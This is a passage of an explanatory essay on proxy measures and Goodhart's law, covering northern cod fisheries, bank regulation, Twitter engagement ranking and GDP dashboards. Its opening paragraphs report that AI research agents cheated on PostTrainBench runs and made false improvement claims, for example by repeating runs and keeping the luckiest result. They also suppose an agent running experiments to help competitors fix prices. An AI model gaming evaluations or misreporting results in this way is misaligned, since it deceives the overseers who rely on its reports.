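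False claims mattered because the agents acted on them. In the training-speed contest, 60% of the experiments that built on a claimed improvement built on one that was not real. Noise was the main cause of the false claims, because running the same configuration twice often changed the result more than a new idea did. Alpha Arena has the same problem on a larger scale, but in the training-speed contest a researcher can repeat an experiment in an afternoon.

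The 16% and 29% figures depend on measurements from the benchmarks, so an evaluator could not have calculated them from the agents' records alone. A shop rarely has comparable measurements. If Luna concluded that moving the candles had increased sales, an evaluator could check whether it had compared sales before and after the move, but the weather or a nearby festival might still explain the increase.

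Some outside evidence supports the method's detection of cheating. Auditors of PostTrainBench, the third benchmark, had found cheating in 11 of 90 runs, and the method flagged ten of these. It also flagged about a dozen other runs. These are not necessarily false positives, because the auditors looked for specific offences, while Shi and colleagues also count practices such as repeating a run and keeping the luckiest result.

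The scores depend on how much of an agent's reasoning is in the record. Claude Opus 5 scored only 0.08 for its experiments, compared with 0.51 for GPT-5.5. Shi and colleagues explain that models whose records omit their reasoning score low on this measure, so the gap may be weak evidence of which model is the better researcher. The scores also don't measure whether the research has a good purpose. An agent could get excellent scores for evidence and experiments by running well-designed experiments on how best to persuade its competitors to fix prices.

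## Records from fisheries, banks and social media

The trials of AI agents in shops and online communities lasted weeks or months. Fisheries and banks have much longer records, and social media platforms have far more data. In all three fields, managers had to choose a measure of success and act on it while people's livelihoods or social lives were at stake.

### The largest catch a stock can replace

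For much of the twentieth century, fisheries managers aimed for the *maximum sustainable yield*, the largest catch that a stock can replace year after year. A stock that has filled its habitat has little room to grow, and a very small stock has few parents, so the largest surplus comes somewhere in between. In the simplest model, a stock of S tonnes grows each year by

rS(1 − S/K)

where K is the size of the stock without fishing and r is its growth rate when fish are few. Growth is greatest when S is half of K. If K is 1,000 tonnes and r is 0.4, the maximum sustainable yield is 100 tonnes a year from a stock of 500.

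A small mistake in this calculation can destroy the stock. Suppose the managers overestimate the yield by a tenth and allow boats to catch 110 tonnes a year. After ten years the stock has fallen from 500 to 387 tonnes, a decline that managers might miss in noisy survey data. But a smaller stock grows less, so the decline speeds up, and in the 22nd year the boats catch the last fish. The stock that harvesters destroyed in the earlier fishing model could not breed below 20 tonnes, but a fixed quota can destroy a stock that has no such threshold.

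*An Epitaph for the Concept of Maximum Sustained Yield* (1977), by the Canadian fisheries biologist Peter Larkin, argues against managing fisheries for the largest catch that can be sustained year after year. Heavy fishing removes the older fish and leaves a stock of mostly young ones, which a few bad breeding years can ruin. A quota for a whole region can wipe out its less productive local populations. Fleets cannot take the maximum yield of both a predator and its prey at the same time. The largest catch is also rarely the most profitable, because the last few tonnes cost the most to find.

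Canada was already trying to be more cautious with northern cod, the stock off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland. After it took control of the waters out to 200 miles in 1977, it set quotas meant to take only about a fifth of the fishable stock each year, which required knowing how many fish there were.

### Why the catch rates stayed high

Counting fish at sea is difficult, so the scientists relied partly on *catch per unit of effort*, such as tonnes per hour of trawling. If an hour of trawling always catches the same share of the stock, the catch rate falls in proportion to the stock. But that share changes if the fish or the crews behave differently.

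Suppose 1,000 tonnes of cod live in 20 patches of 50 tonnes each, and a trawler catches 5% of a patch, or 2.5 tonnes, in an hour. The stock then falls to 250 tonnes. If the remaining fish crowd into five patches of 50 tonnes and the crew can find them, the trawler still catches 2.5 tonnes an hour. The average catch of a research ship that lowers its net at random places would fall by three-quarters.

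George Rose and David Kulka's *Hyperaggregation of fish and fisheries* (1999) describes this pattern in the northern cod fishery, where trawlers' catch rates rose as the cod declined. Inshore fishers, who waited for the cod to come to the coast each summer, complained of poor catches during the 1980s. Research surveys also gave lower estimates than the trawlers' catch rates did, but the survey results varied a lot from year to year. Scientists used both the surveys and the catch rates, overestimated the stock, and recommended quotas that took a much larger share of it than they intended.

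According to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026), the yearly catch peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, went through a long decline, recovered briefly in the 1980s, and then collapsed. The government imposed a moratorium in 1992, which put about 30,000 people out of work. The spawning stock reached its lowest point in 1995.

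### A healthy stock by a revised standard

Canada lifted the moratorium in 2024. Its fisheries department now places northern cod in a critical, cautious or healthy zone, with boundaries at 40% and 80% of the spawning stock that would give the maximum sustainable yield, so it still uses the concept Larkin opposed. In 2026 the department estimated the spawning stock at 542,000 tonnes, with a 70% chance of being in the healthy zone. The fisheries minister then raised the quota from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes (Fisheries and Oceans Canada, *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent*, 2026).

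Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn't Mean Recovery* objects that the stock's status improved largely because the department changed its reference points, and that the amount of cod has not meaningfully increased. This is only partly right. The department acknowledges that lowering the reference points has improved the status more than the amount of fish would justify. The spawning stock was stable between 2016 and 2024, so the reopening depended heavily on a new model and a new limit. But the 2026 assessment applies the same reference points to every year, and it still shows the stock rising from 1.4 times the critical limit in 2024 to 2.3 times in 2026, an estimated 60% increase in spawning cod.

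The estimate is uncertain. Fishers are returning fewer tags from marked cod than expected, which conflicts with the surveys and the reported catches. The scientists left out the tagging data since 2020 to make the model more stable, but they do not yet know why the returns fell.

They also projected what different catches would do to the stock by 2029.

| Total catch per year | Chance of decline | Chance of being in the critical zone | Chance of being in the healthy zone |
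|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 1% | 79% |
| 42,867 tonnes | 36% | 3% | 68% |
| 64,301 tonnes | 44% | 5% | 60% |
| 85,734 tonnes | 53% | 8% | 53% |

Oceana Canada's *Northern Cod and Capelin Quota Decisions Prioritize Short-term Gains Over Long-term Abundance* (2026) puts the total catch under the new quota at more than 65,000 tonnes, close to the catch in the third row. That is about 21,000 tonnes a year more than in the second row, for a two-point increase in the risk of the stock being in the critical zone. The table cannot show whether the extra catch justifies the extra risk, and the department has not defined a target size for the stock or a maximum rate of fishing. Oceana wanted more caution, while the fishers' union FFAW-Unifor (2026) welcomed the stock's healthy status and said its members had seen signs of rebuilding for years.

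### Safer banks in a riskier system

Before the financial crisis of 2007–2008, supervisors mostly judged banks one at a time. In the summer of 2007, Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, had enough capital under the rules to announce a higher dividend. By September the markets it borrowed from had frozen, and its customers were queuing to withdraw their savings.

A decision that makes one bank safer can make the banking system more fragile. Suppose two banks each have 100 to invest and fail if they lose more than 20. They can buy two independent assets, each with an 8% chance of losing 30% of its value in a given year and a 2% chance of losing 80%. If each bank puts all its money into a different asset, it fails whenever that asset loses value, so it has a 10% chance of failing that year.

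Now suppose that both banks diversify by putting half their money into each asset. A 30% loss on one asset costs a bank only 15, which it survives. It fails only if one asset loses 80% or both lose 30%, and the chance of that is

(1 − 0.98²) + 0.08² = 0.046

No other split gives a bank a lower risk. But the two banks now own the same things, so they always fail together.

| | Each bank buys one asset | Both banks buy half of each |
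|---|---|---|
| A particular bank fails | 10% | 4.6% |
| At least one bank fails | 19% | 4.6% |
| Both banks fail | 1% | 4.6% |

Diversifying cuts each bank's risk by more than half but makes a joint failure almost five times as likely. If a joint failure does twice the damage of a single one, diversifying is still better. It becomes worse if a joint failure does more than five times the damage of a single one. That could happen if, when only one bank fails, a surviving bank takes over its customers and keeps lending to them.

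The example leaves out panic selling and loans between banks, both of which can spread a failure further. Scientific American's *Can ecological models explain global financial markets* quotes Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England and the ecologist Robert May, who warned that banks which all do the same thing may minimise their own risks while maximising the chance that the whole system collapses. Rules for individual banks can have a similar effect. *Why the micro-prudential regulation fails* (Zhou, 2010) compares a simple model of banks with and without a capital requirement, the minimum amount of their own money that they must hold against losses. With the requirement, each bank takes less risk, but their failures become more closely linked.

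Regulators have since added system-level measures. The banks whose failure would do the most damage to others must hold extra capital, and the Bank of England runs exercises that test banks together with investment funds and other firms. The second exercise assumes a five-year global recession, according to the Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026). More than 40 firms are taking part, and in the scenario share prices fall by 35% and the British economy shrinks by 4%, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *Bank of England tests resilience of private markets to severe global shock* (2026).

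The Bank of England wants to know whether the firms' reactions would make the downturn worse. If ten funds each plan to raise cash by selling similar loans, each plan may look sound on its own, but there may not be enough buyers for all ten. The results, due in early 2027, may reveal such conflicts, but they will not determine how much risk of joint failure the public should accept in return for cheaper credit.

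### What Twitter's engagement ranking amplified

Social media platforms can measure success every time someone clicks. Many rank posts by predicted *engagement*, which includes replies, shares and viewing time. These platforms treat engagement as a sign that people want to see a post. In April 2023 Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would spend at least two minutes on a tweet.

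Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this with 806 American Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for each user, hiding them during collection. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed, which is what a chronological feed would show. Each user then rated all the tweets in random order.

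The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the chronological feed, in standard deviations of the chronological ratings.

| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
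| Reader's wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of +0.47 would mean that the average tweet chosen by the algorithm was angrier than 68% of the tweets in the chronological feed.

Engagement was a bad guide to which political tweets users wanted, but they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, so the study does not show that engagement is a bad guide to everything people want. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement feed made people spend more time on the platform. A manager who looked only at that figure would have missed users' dissatisfaction with the feed's political content.

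Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on what users said they wanted. A tweet scored 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, −1 if the user did not, and 0 if the user was indifferent. The new feed consisted of the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about 20 and contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed.

The new feed was less partisan and hostile, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. When the researchers instead used hostility to break ties between tweets with equal scores, they greatly reduced hostile content without increasing exposure to the reader's own side. But that rule adds a preference for civility that the users' scores did not contain, so someone has to justify it. The simulation had very few tweets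 to choose from, whereas a platform could search a much larger pool for civil tweets by political opponents.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical relationship tends to break down when policymakers rely on it for control. This became known as *Goodhart's law*. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave it its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

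In cod fishing, banking and social media, a proxy stopped tracking what it stood for once people acted on it or on the incentives behind it. The causes differed, and so do the remedies.

Trawler crews went where the fish were, as they would have done if nobody had been recording their catch rates, so the catch rate did not track the size of the stock. A random survey avoids this problem because the research crew does not choose where to fish based on where cod are most plentiful.

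In the banking example, the measure stays accurate, and each bank's risk does fall to 4.6%. The error is to assume that safer banks must make the whole system safer. Measuring each bank more precisely would not correct that error, so the supervisor has to measure risk across the system.

Engagement ranking fits Goodhart's law most closely. A platform that selects tweets for engagement also selects for whatever attracts it, including anger. Writers can learn what gets attention and produce more of it. Asking users what they want is a useful check because the platform does not yet rank by their answers. If it did, writers might learn to flatter their readers' political side, and the survey scores would become less reliable too.

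### Thirty-one indicators and no total

Governments have a similar problem with gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the goods and services a country produces. When Newfoundland's trawlers landed more cod, GDP included the value of the catch but did not subtract the value of the fish lost from the sea.

One official response is to report several measures side by side. *Counting What Counts* (2026), a report the United Nations Secretary-General commissioned from the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, proposes a dashboard of 31 indicators. They include household income, healthy life expectancy, homicides, loneliness, the wealth share of the richest 1% and the state of natural resources. Nearly half come from the UN's existing Sustainable Development Goals, so many countries already collect the data.

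The expert group acknowledges that a dashboard cannot show whether a country is better off overall when some indicators improve and others get worse. With 31 indicators, results will nearly always be mixed. If each indicator were equally likely to improve or get worse each year, independently of the others, all of them would improve together about once in two billion years. A government and its opponents will therefore nearly always both be able to cite indicators that support their case.

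The group also considered single headline numbers but could not agree on any. One option adjusts average household income for inequality. Suppose country A has an average income of 30,000 and a Gini coefficient of 0.45, while country B has 26,000 and 0.30. A simple version multiplies income by 1 minus the Gini coefficient, which gives A 16,500 and B 18,200. If the evaluator halves the deduction for inequality, A leads with 23,250 to B's 22,100. The ranking again depends on the weights, and the group accepts that choosing them is a value judgement. The United Nations (2026) reports that governments are also divided, with some wanting no headline number, others a few, and others a single index.

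A dashboard postpones the trade-off between its measures but does not remove it. The minister who set the cod quota had separate estimates of the spawning stock, its death rate, its food supply and the risks of fishing, but she still had to set one quota in tonnes. A finance minister with 31 indicators likewise has to set one budget. Postponing the choice can be useful because different officials can weigh the same figures differently and critics can see what each decision gave up, whereas an index applies one set of weights to every decision. But a dashboard offers little protection if officials do not have to explain their choices.

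It also leaves open how to compare effects that arrive at different times. At a UN meeting in July 2026, George Gray Molina of the UN Development Programme said that safety and happiness can change from day to day, while climate and natural resources change over decades. He said nobody has worked out how to make policy that handles both.

### Long records without a second run

The cod assessment covers more than 70 years, including the decades of large catches before the collapse and the three decades before the department called the stock healthy again. A short trial would have missed most of this. The fishers and bankers in these records had far more to lose than participants in a laboratory game about a shared resource, so their behaviour is better evidence of how people treat a measure when their income depends on it.

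But nobody can rerun the 1980s with smaller cod quotas. In the department's model, less than a third of cod aged five or more would have died each year from causes other than fishing before the early 1990s. The rate then rose sharply, to over 90% at its peak. The department associates the collapse of the wider ecosystem with both extreme cold and overfishing. Jeffrey Hutchings and Ransom Myers argued in *What Can Be Learned from the Collapse of a Renewable Resource?* (1994) that overfishing alone explained the loss of the cod. If cold killed many of the fish, smaller quotas might have saved fewer of them than the fishing model suggests.

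Cod off southern Newfoundland have been in the critical zone since 2000, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada, and *New Data on 3Ps Cod Stock Shows Lowest Levels in History* (Fagan, 2026) reports no sign of recovery. The department puts the stock in the northern Gulf of St Lawrence at 30% of its critical limit. These neighbouring stocks show that the recovery of northern cod was not inevitable, but the stocks differ in their food, water and fishing history, so comparing them cannot show how much the moratorium helped.

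Even when bank regulators succeed, their success can be hard to prove. The Atlanta Fed points out that if a regulator foresees a crisis and prevents it, critics can say the crisis would not have happened even without the regulator's action.

Milli and colleagues have a much better comparison, because every user rated tweets from both feeds. Their sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, however, and they observed the feeds at only one point in time. Over a longer period, the engagement algorithm influences whom people follow and what others write, so it also changes the chronological feed. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram that lasted up to three months found no significant effect of feed ranking on hostility between political groups. But they changed what participants saw while most other users kept writing for the usual algorithm, so they could not show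 what would happen if a platform changed its ranking for everyone.
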